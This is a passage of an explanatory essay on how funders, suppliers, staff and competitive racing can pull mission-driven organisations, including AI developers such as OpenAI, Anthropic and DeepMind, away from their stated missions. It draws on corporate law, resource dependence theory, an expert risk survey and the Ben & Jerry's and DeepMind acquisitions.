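# How investors, partners and competition can pull a mission-driven organisation off its mission

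## What do capture and the compulsion to race mean?

A funder can push an organisation off its mission by threatening to stop the money. A rival can do it without making any threat, because an organisation that pauses to keep a promise falls behind a rival that doesn't pause. Companies that claim to build artificial intelligence (AI) for the good of humanity now face both pressures. The two call for different remedies, because a company can sometimes find another funder but cannot choose its competitors.

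### Organisations with a mission

A mission-driven organisation puts a public purpose above profit in its founding documents or public commitments. It can take several legal forms, some of which bind it to that purpose more firmly than others.

A nonprofit holds its mission most firmly. It may run a business and pay its managers well, but it has no shareholders and nobody may take its profits out. In the United States, an organisation qualifies for charitable status only if it operates exclusively for exempt purposes and none of its earnings go to a private shareholder or individual, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*. A nonprofit can also control an ordinary company. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists Carlsberg, Rolex, IKEA and the *Guardian* among the businesses controlled by a foundation or trust.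 In Denmark, about 1,400 such foundations account for more than 70 per cent of stock-market value.

These businesses puzzle economists, who would expect managers to serve themselves when no shareholders are watching them. In the essay's account, a shared purpose partly replaces shareholders by restraining managers and motivating staff. That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to put an AI company under a nonprofit, but the essay counts profit, product quality, working conditions and survival as success. A brewery can do well on all four without ever having to keep a promise that would mean losing the market.

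A public benefit corporation (PBC) gives a mission weaker protection. It is a for-profit company whose directors must also serve a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic incorporated, the state code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

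The strength of that requirement depends on fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act loyally and carefully when managing other people's affairs. Under the Delaware Code, the public benefit does not give directors a duty to the people it is meant to help. Directors satisfy their duty to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The law therefore protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of returns, but it gives nearly as much protection to those who would rather not.

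Three AI developers recur throughout the debate, and Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, sets their legal forms and missions side by side:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, then added a business that capped investors' profits, and now operates through a PBC whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove; its stated goal is to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole".
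- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, is a PBC with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of its directors; its certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".
- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation, and describes its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

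The missions are worded almost identically but differ in their legal backing. DeepMind's rests on a public statement. OpenAI's charter has the strongest wording, declaring a primary fiduciary duty "to humanity", but Delaware law gives members of the public no such claim on the public benefit corporation that now runs the business.

Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up resolving tensions "in favor of financial interest", whatever their structure. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether investors or rivals made them do it, or whether the people in charge preferred it.

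### Capture, compulsion and drift

Capture occurs when outsiders that an organisation depends on gain enough power that its decisions follow their interests instead of its mission. These outsiders may be investors, suppliers of computing power, large customers or governments. They don't need to own the organisation or give it orders, because managers who know that the next payment depends on one partner can work out what that partner would like.

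Under strategic compulsion, an organisation keeps its mission and no outsider controls it, but breaking a commitment has become its best response to what rivals do. A developer might believe that a new model needs another six months of testing, but also that a less careful company will use those months to take its customers, its researchers and its influence over how the technology develops. Releasing the model early can then seem to serve the mission better than waiting.

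Race dynamics, the wider condition that produces such dilemmas, are the pressure on competing developers to trade caution for speed because they have a lot to lose by falling behind. Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organisation away from its stated purpose, whatever the cause. An organisation can drift because a funder pressured it, because a rival outpaced it, or because it hired many people who cared little about its founding documents.

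### Telling them apart

A developer might promise to finish testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, then release it with half the tests done. To explain the broken promise, we have to ask what would have happened under other conditions.

- If removing the outsider would restore the old behaviour, the case is capture. Give this developer a patient funder and it finishes the tests.
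- If a rival's restraint would restore it, the case is compulsion. The same funder stays, the competitor agrees to wait, and the developer finishes the tests.
- If neither would, the leaders changed their minds or never held the mission firmly.

Leaders can have good reasons for changing their minds. They may have learned, for example, that the tests detected nothing useful. But then one would expect them to replace the tests with a better precaution, and it is fair to check whether they have.

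An organisation's reasons for abandoning a promise have to be inferred from indirect evidence, such as timing. A promise dropped the week before a funding deadline suggests pressure from investors, while one dropped the week after a competitor's launch suggests pressure to race. If another company kept its word in similar circumstances, that weakens the claim that keeping it was impossible. Leaders' own explanations deserve some suspicion, because it is more comfortable to blame competitors than to admit to wanting the market.

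Applying the tests one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the investor's demand and the rival's speed would each have been enough to force the early release. Removing only one of them would not restore the old behaviour, so the leaders would wrongly appear to have chosen freely. Before blaming them, one has to imagine both pressures gone at once. In other cases, removing either pressure would have been enough to save the promise, which means the two were working together and neither deserves the whole blame.

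The boundary between compulsion and choice is the hardest to draw, because the "best reply" depends on what the organisation wants. Racing is also the best reply for leaders who care mostly about market share. An organisation is compelled in the strict sense only if its leaders still rank the mission first and believe, with some reason, that keeping the commitment would damage the mission. Formal models of racing can be used to examine whether a developer that puts safety first could end up in that position.

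### How capital and speed feed each other

In practice, the two pressures usually occur together, linked by the cost of developing AI. Lévesque describes AI companies that must keep raising money to cover the growing cost of training and running their systems. By September 2025 Anthropic had raised over $30 billion, including $13 billion in a single round that month. Donations are unlikely to supply enough money for a developer to keep up with the leaders.

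Funding an organisation gives investors and partners power over it, and shares are only one of several ways they can acquire that power. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* treats cloud computing, as well as venture stakes, as a way for Amazon, Microsoft and Google to exercise control without full ownership.

Outsiders who expect a return have reason to want the company to move faster. Someone who bought in at a high valuation profits only if the company's value rises further, which favours earlier releases and larger models. Each release puts pressure on competitors, who raise more money to respond. Keeping pace then costs every company more, including the one that moved first, and it has to go back to investors for another round. A developer can join this race on principle, believing that it must work at the frontier to make the frontier safer, and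 still find after a few rounds that its backers have a say in how fast it goes.

Two links in this circle are weak. First, revenue can replace investment. Lévesque cites a filing in which Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or under 4 per cent of revenue. A company that close to breaking even needs investors less for its daily costs, although it may still need them for data centres, and it may come to depend on its largest customers instead. Second, investors do not always gain from more speed. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, regulation and a collapse in the value of their shares, so a far-sighted investor might prefer caution, though how often investors are that far-sighted is an empirical question.

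### Why this matters for catastrophic risk

Many of the precautions against the worst outcomes of AI are voluntary. A developer tests its own model for abilities such as helping to build weapons or break into computer systems, then decides whether to add safeguards or hold the model back. This works if the developer wants to be careful and is able to be. Capture and the compulsion to race can leave a developer unable to act on its good intentions, so conscientious founders are not a sufficient safeguard.

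Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence on how seriously specialists take the race, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. One of the 24 risks the experts rated was "competitive dynamics", meaning an AI race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

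For each risk the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did so once for a future in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. Four risks came out at the top on average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
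|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

"Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisational-scale damage to something like democracy, so 16.6 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and just 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Only nine participants reported working at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of risk specialists with no record as forecasters, and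 that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The percentages also cannot be added together, because a race causes harm largely through other risks on the list, such as dangerous capabilities released too soon.

The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent is the most interesting figure for thinking about remedies. Only dangerous capabilities showed a drop as large, about ten points. The experts may consider racing unusually easy to reduce. But the study cannot confirm this, because the survey did not specify the pragmatic measures and a risk that starts high has more room to fall.

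The experts' written comments differ on whether firms can resist the pressure to race. One expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harm was probable, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", such as jointly owning an insurance company, policing one another through it and setting minimum standards, since no developer wants the public backlash that would follow a disaster. The same expert was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.

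Saeri and colleagues agree more with the pessimist. They call the situation a collective-action problem because a developer that slows down bears all of the competitive disadvantage, while everyone benefits from the added safety. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, they conclude that voluntary action is not enough and that enforced rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. The survey supports this argument only loosely, because its questions covered how bad the harms might be and who should prevent them, but not which remedies work, and it did not test how any company responds to a rival.

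The panel was clearer about responsibility. For most risks, it assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It assigned comparatively little to the firms that supply computing power and data, although they may have considerable influence over what developers can afford to do. Pressure to race also affects regulators, because a developer that finds caution expensive has a motive to lobby for weaker rules. The same pressure could therefore cause both of the groups the panel held most responsible to fail at once.

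## How do funders and partners gain power over an organisation they do not own?

A supplier who can cut off something irreplaceable has influence over a company without owning any shares in it. The usual account of this influence is resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out in *The External Control of Organizations*. Its core idea, which comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, is that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere (Davis and Cobb, 2009, *Resource Dependence Theory*).

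Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, break an organisation's dependence on an outsider down into how badly it needs the outsider's resource, how free the outsider is to withhold it, and how few other sources there are. Every organisation needs electricity, but an electric company gains little influence over its customers because it cannot simply refuse to sell to them.

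Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource that accounts for a tiny part of an organisation's spending can still be critical if the organisation could not function without it. A few dozen researchers who know how to train the largest models might be critical to an AI developer, even though it spends far less on their pay than on chips.

An organisation and its partner can depend on each other, in which case the one that could manage longer without the other has more power. In Davis and Cobb's example, General Motors needed Fisher Body's car bodies and Fisher needed General Motors' orders. Similarly, a cloud company that has built data centres for one AI developer, and put that developer's models into its own products, also has something to lose from a dispute.

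In Nienhüser's account, outsiders who control critical resources influence the choice of executives, who then make decisions that suit those outsiders. Giving in also tends to invite further demands, because one success leads the outsider to expect another.

Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb are more doubtful because the early studies compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the companies inside them. One finding concerned competitors who shared directors, which US law had banned since 1914, but the industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug makers with paint makers. Nienhüser concedes that the theory does not predict when an organisation will comply or resist, so it can show who has leverage over an AI company but not whether the company will give way.

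### How outsiders apply pressure

Investors often promise a large sum and pay it in parts. Google agreed in 2023 to invest "up to" $2 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon doubled its own investment to $8 billion a year later, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. An investor who pays in stages can threaten to withhold the next payment, and the organisation is most vulnerable when it has already budgeted for that money. Controlling the board is little help, because the board can't force an outsider to invest. A contract can require the investor to pay, but only if its conditions leave the investor no room for judgement.

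A funder can also write the change it wants into the contract. For example, the contract can turn an investment into debt unless the organisation adopts a legal form that investors prefer by a certain date. OpenAI accepted a condition of this kind in 2024. A board that accepts such a condition can still legally refuse to make the change, but the organisation must then find the money to repay the debt.

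Convertible debt can also protect a mission. The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses "flexible low yield paper", low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion reduces the other shareholders' stakes. Few lenders will accept a low return to support someone else's mission, so companies cannot raise much this way.

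Supplying computing power may give an outsider the most direct hold over an AI developer. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, as they stood in September 2024. The agreements required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, an arrangement the staff call "circular spending". Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its "exclusive cloud provider", according to Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

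OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press rather than an official filing, suggest that its dependence on Microsoft lasted. About 81 per cent of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published in the newsletter capefearadvisors.

A board can vote to leave its supplier, but the organisation then has to break contracts and adapt software that its engineers tailored to that supplier's machines. The FTC staff also found that the agreements gave cloud companies access to some of the developers' intellectual property, finances and usage figures. This access further weakens a developer's position, because a partner that can build a similar model loses less if the developer leaves.

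A company rich enough to hire all of an organisation's staff can threaten to do so, and the organisation's board cannot order them to stay. The organisation would keep its legal rights, such as ownership of its code and models, but have nobody to exercise them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft assured every OpenAI employee of a job.

The staff's own shares add to the pressure. In February 2024 OpenAI employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without such an arrangement, so the outside buyer can threaten to call off the sale. A company can remove the votes attached to staff shares and limit when employees may sell them, but employees still stand to lose just as much if the board makes an unprofitable decision.

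Some organisations give an important funder a seat on the board, which Davis and Cobb describe as "trading sovereignty for support". The funder's director learns of plans early, argues against those the funder dislikes and can warn colleagues that the funding may stop. Legal control limits this influence fairly well, because the organisation can cap the number of seats and every director owes loyalty to the company, not to whoever nominated them. Davis and Cobb report that, because of this duty, executives by the 1990s tended to think it a bad idea to offer a supplier a seat. But some of the agreements the FTC staff studied also included consultation rights, which let a partner give its views without taking on a director's duties.

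After a company lists on the stock market, anyone can buy or sell its shares. Investors who sell push the share price down, although the company keeps the money it has already raised. New shares then raise less, and staff who are paid partly in shares earn less. Investors can also vote out directors or sell to a bidder who wants to run the company differently. Founders with special shares can block these votes and bids, but they cannot stop investors from selling.

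### Why a well-meaning shareholder sells

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave ethical spending to their owners. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that this works only if owners can separately undo the harm companies do. Shareholders can give their dividends to charity, but they may have no way of reversing the damage from an oil well. People who care about pollution in daily life should therefore want the companies they own to take it into account too. Listed companies may fail to do so because of what Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift", in which takeovers push a company towards profit even when most of its shareholders would vote against the change.

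In their model, each shareholder gives social harm a personal weight, λ, between 0 and 1. A shareholder whose vote decides the matter will refuse the harmful course if

λ × harm > the money gained by accepting it.

Suppose a share is worth $100 if the firm behaves well and $110 if it behaves badly, and that behaving badly harms society by $20 a share. Society loses overall, because $110 minus $20 is $90. One shareholder gives the harm half weight, counting it as $10. A bidder who plans to run the firm badly offers $105 a share. If this shareholder's vote decides the outcome, they refuse, because a gain of $5 does not make up for $10 of harm.

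Now suppose the bidder avoids a vote and offers to buy the shares. The same shareholder owns a few out of many millions and has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. That chance reduces the $10 to a thousandth of a cent, so only the money matters. If the bid fails, anyone who sold at $105 can buy back at $100. If it succeeds, the new owner can force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, say $102. Selling is better in both cases. Everybody reasons the same way, so the bid succeeds and the bidder makes $5 on every share, even if most sellers would have voted no. Directors who see this coming may start behaving badly themselves to keep the bidder away.

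Nobody has the same incentive to buy a harmful firm and reform it. A well-meaning buyer would have to pay $110 for a share that is worth $100 once the firm behaves well. In the model, the buyer gets no satisfaction from doing good to offset the $10 loss.

All this assumes that people feel responsible for harm only when they decide on it. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the subjects preferred not to have to choose whether to share some money. They also consider shareholders who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. For these shareholders, the $10 would again outweigh the $5, and they would refuse to sell.

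Hart and Zingales concede that takeovers of this kind are largely a thing of the past in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to pay the last shareholders much less than the first. Many companies also have "poison pills", defences that in practice force a bidder to win a vote. The drift may survive because directors and fund managers believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price, a belief Hart and Zingales think is mistaken.

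Competition complicates the model because a firm that behaves well may lose the market to its only rival, if that rival already uses a cheaper, harmful method. The rival may then do more damage than the firm would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether this makes it acceptable for the firm to use the method too. An AI developer under strategic compulsion faces much the same question.

### Staff and suppliers in the bidder's place

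When the *Harvard Law Review* published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, so no bidder could appeal to scattered shareholders. The chapter argues that their founders had guarded against the wrong people, because they limited the power of shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to staff and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Unlike ordinary shareholders, who mostly wait for the company to grow, researchers and cloud suppliers can stop it from working.

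Employees on a salary and suppliers who expect cash generally prefer a stable company, because they lose their jobs or their money if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Paying them in shares instead gives them a large part of the gains, which can make a risky and profitable strategy worth supporting. According to the chapter, young companies pay in shares because they have little else to offer.

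The chapter's comparison with a takeover can be taken further. A company that offers jobs to an organisation's whole workforce resembles the bidder, and the employees resemble small shareholders, except that they are selling their labour. Each employee can reason that their own signature on a threat to resign will not decide anything. If the organisation is going to collapse, they are better off with the other job arranged, and if it survives, they can stay. An employee might therefore sign even if they would have voted for caution in a secret, decisive ballot.

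The comparison has limits because colleagues, unlike scattered shareholders, talk to one another and feel loyalty to a leader. Staff may also sincerely think the board is wrong. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what motivated people at OpenAI, and large shareholdings do not prove that money was the reason.

One remedy it considers is to tie the number of shares employees receive to whether the company meets safety goals. Such awards usually run for about three years, but some dangers may take much longer to appear, and whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay. A company could instead pay in cash, raised through debt that favours the mission. That looked unrealistic for a young company in 2025, but Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It could now afford to pay more of its staff's compensation in cash, although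 it would still have to compete with employers that offer shares.

### When a bidder cannot win control

Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing, published in October 2026, show how much pressure remains even when founders have ruled out a hostile bid. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a single share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and that a trust elects most of the board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that strategic partners hold shares with almost no votes. A bidder could therefore buy every share on sale without gaining control of the company.

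The threat to withhold the next round of funding is also weak while Anthropic has so much cash. Its suppliers have more power over it. Anthropic has followed the standard advice of resource dependence theory by using several suppliers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, among others. None of them could paralyse the company as easily as Microsoft could once have paralysed OpenAI, though several also build competing models.

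Long contracts make a sudden cut-off less likely but leave Anthropic with large bills. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it cannot cancel. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their shares "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, of which $16.8 billion came in the last three months. If Anthropic held back an important model for half a year, it would still owe these payments while losing sales to rivals, so it would be under pressure to release the model even if no supplier made a threat.

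Customers have some power too. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). None accounted for more than 10 per cent, so Anthropic could survive losing any one of them, but offending several at once would be riskier.

Staff shares have less predictable effects. Insiders may have to wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026). Until then, employees have a strong interest in the share price. Afterwards, those who have sold can better afford to resign on principle or leave for a rival. The founders also have a financial interest, since each holds more than 240 million ordinary shares. Special voting shares keep control away from outsiders but do not remove that interest.

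Anthropic warns investors that competitive pressure, the departure of senior people and very fast growth could move it away from its mission, the Greek outlet newmoney reports in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. All three could do so without any change in who owns its shares.

### The case for outside investors

A board that nobody can remove can keep investors out, but Hart and Zingales warn that it also protects incompetent managers. They think permanent, like-minded boards work well in charitable foundations, where the main task is to decide who gets the money and values matter more than skill. In a business, bad management can do so much damage that they doubt founders should try to entrench a board at all. An AI developer with a safety mission needs both sound values and great technical competence, and a sincere board could still fall short on competence.

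Executives who want more power or an easier life can justify almost anything as service to the mission, because "the benefit of humanity" is harder to measure than profit. Outsiders may be unable to challenge them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that in a nonprofit, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. Venture capitalists, by contrast, often sit on the board, know the industry and watch the managers closely. The chapter adds that they make most of their money from one or two enormous successes, which gives them a reason to encourage risk.

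Investors are good at spotting waste because it costs them money, but most harm to strangers does not, so the pressure they put on managers protects the mission only some of the time. This is a reason to give someone the power to remove managers, but not necessarily investors alone.

Outside shareholders sometimes press a company to take environmental and social measures that might lower its market value, as *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) observes. The paper proposes countering amoral drift by letting shareholders vote on such questions, because people who would sell to a harmful bidder may still vote against harm. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 per cent would let them block a greedy bidder, but it would also let them defeat such a vote even if every other shareholder wanted the company to be more careful.

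## What happens to a mission when the organisation is sold?

When an organisation sells itself to a larger company, its many investors are replaced by a single owner, who supplies the money and usually chooses the board. Founders who care about the mission therefore ask for promises to protect it before they sign, while the buyer still needs their consent. After the sale, the buyer owns the organisation to which it made those promises. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI laboratory DeepMind both obtained such promises when they were sold.

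### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and combined the business with charity and political campaigning. In 2000 the company's board accepted a $326 million offer ($43.60 a share) from Unilever, a consumer goods group, according to Just Food. The founders said they would have preferred to stay independent, Food Online (2000) reported.

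Directors who sell control of an American company usually have to seek the best price for its shareholders. In 2026 a Delaware judge exempted the directors of public benefit corporations from this duty, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). If an AI developer is a public benefit corporation, its board could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer who offered better protection for the mission, but it would not have to.

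The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement is public because Ben Cohen attached it to a court filing, *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). The agreement set up a board of eleven, including seven independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect the people they chose. It could not remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

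The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block new products, changes to product standards, marketing material and uses of the trademark if a majority reasonably judged them inconsistent with what the brand stood for. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It appointed the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board, and it made the final decision on the annual business plan.

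This division of powers seems to have worked for about twenty years. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called it "a happy union" in which the brand grew to €1 billion and kept its social mission. Even as he broke with Unilever, Greenfield wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025) that Ben & Jerry's had spoken out for more than 20 years under Unilever's ownership, partly because of the merger agreement.

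### How the agreement broke down

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued over the end of a 34-year business relationship, and a group of investors sued Unilever, Ben & Jerry's parent company, for allegedly misleading them about the decision, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever then arranged for Zinger to keep selling the ice cream. In July 2022 the Ben & Jerry's board voted five to two to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. The two sides settled later that year.

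The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's on four occasions from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board (Fortune, 2024). According to *Ben & Jerry's is accusing its parent company of censorship* (Botros, 2025), they added in January 2025 that the head of Unilever's ice cream business had barred a post that mentioned Donald Trump, two days before his inauguration. The directors also accused Unilever of ousting a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

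Unilever had planned since March 2024 to separate its ice cream division, according to van den Hoek's *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025). Ben & Jerry's new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, became independent in December 2025, with Unilever keeping just under 20 per cent. About a week later, Ben & Jerry's announced that directors who had served more than nine years could not stand for re-election (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The rule applied to three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

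Magnum denies that it dismantled the board. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that three independent directors had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign its code of business integrity, and that the nine-year limit applied to board members across the business. The first argument has some support in the merger agreement, which required every director to follow Unilever's code of conduct. The term limit has less support. Directors served one-year terms, but the agreement let the independent directors nominate whomever they liked and obliged the owner to elect their nominees. Magnum can reply that declining to re-elect a director is not the same as removing one.

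The company's charitable foundation lost its funding as well. The agreement guaranteed donations of at least $1.1 million a year, adjusted for prices and sales, but only for ten years. After that, the owner could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Magnum stopped paying, and the foundation joined the lawsuit, as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum said at the time that it remained committed to funding the foundation. In July 2026 the foundation announced that it would close by the end of the year.

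On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors and the foundation could not bring those claims, because the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He did not decide whether Unilever had censored Ben & Jerry's. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. They may also sue in their own names over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

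Days later the company announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed the directors improperly. But they are not obvious corporate loyalists. One runs an environmental charity and chaired the Sierra Club Foundation until the summer, according to ESG Dive. No one knows yet how they will vote on the next controversial statement. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reported that in October Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to move the brand into employee ownership, but that Magnum told Reuters the brand was not for sale.

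If the directors' allegations are true, this is capture. No rival ice cream maker forced the change, and the brand was not failing, since Fortune describes it as Magnum's best performer. The owner seems to have tolerated activism until one stand brought lawsuits and angry investors. The twenty quiet years before that may therefore show only that the mission had not yet caused Unilever much trouble.

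### What DeepMind asked of Google

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that hoped to build artificial general intelligence. The press put the price at around £400 million. The technology site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told Steven Levy, in *The Deep Mind of Demis Hassabis* (2015), that the deal also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

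DeepMind and Google have not published the agreement or a list of the ethics board's members, so any further details come from journalists. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson (2019) reported that the parties had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. If Hodson is right, DeepMind's founders obtained a written promise of far more control than a veto over ice cream advertisements. But the promise would apply only to a technology that did not yet exist, and the public cannot check who was supposed to enforce it.

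DeepMind's leaders apparently did not think the promise was enough, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) reported that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control such a powerful technology. According to Olson, they told staff in spring 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement. Her account relies on people familiar with the negotiations, and Google has never published its side.

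DeepMind's accounts help explain its weak position. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent group waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Its leaders could threaten to resign, but they would have struggled to pay for the laboratory's computers and salaries if Google had let it go. In terms of resource dependence theory, DeepMind's need for Google's money gave Google the leverage.

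In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Google said publicly that it did this to speed up its progress in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. Competition is a more convincing explanation for the merger than a wish to weaken DeepMind's safeguards, although the merger also made it much harder for DeepMind to separate from Google. Hassabis gained influence over Google's products, so he may have seen the merger as a better way to pursue the mission than independence.

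### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a separate promise about weapons in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Its AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Unlike the reported conditions of the DeepMind sale, this pledge was public and covered the whole company, but Google could change it at any time.

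By 2024 some of DeepMind's staff thought Google was breaking the spirit of both promises. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that nearly 200 of them had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied that it was following its principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

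Google removed the list of forbidden applications in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the new principles in a company blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Outsiders do not know whether the conditions of the 2014 sale still apply or what they allow, so the removal does not prove that Google broke them.

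The post presents the change as a response to competition between countries, which would make it strategic compulsion, but that explanation is only partly convincing. A company can supply a democratic government with office software, translation or cyber defence while refusing to build weapons, and Google grew enormously during the seven years when it said it would refuse. Hassabis also put his name to the change, ten years after he described the military ban as a condition of the sale. He may have sincerely changed his mind about what the mission required. If so, a better contract would have helped only if it had given somebody else the right to object.

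### Evidence from hospitals, lenders and foundations

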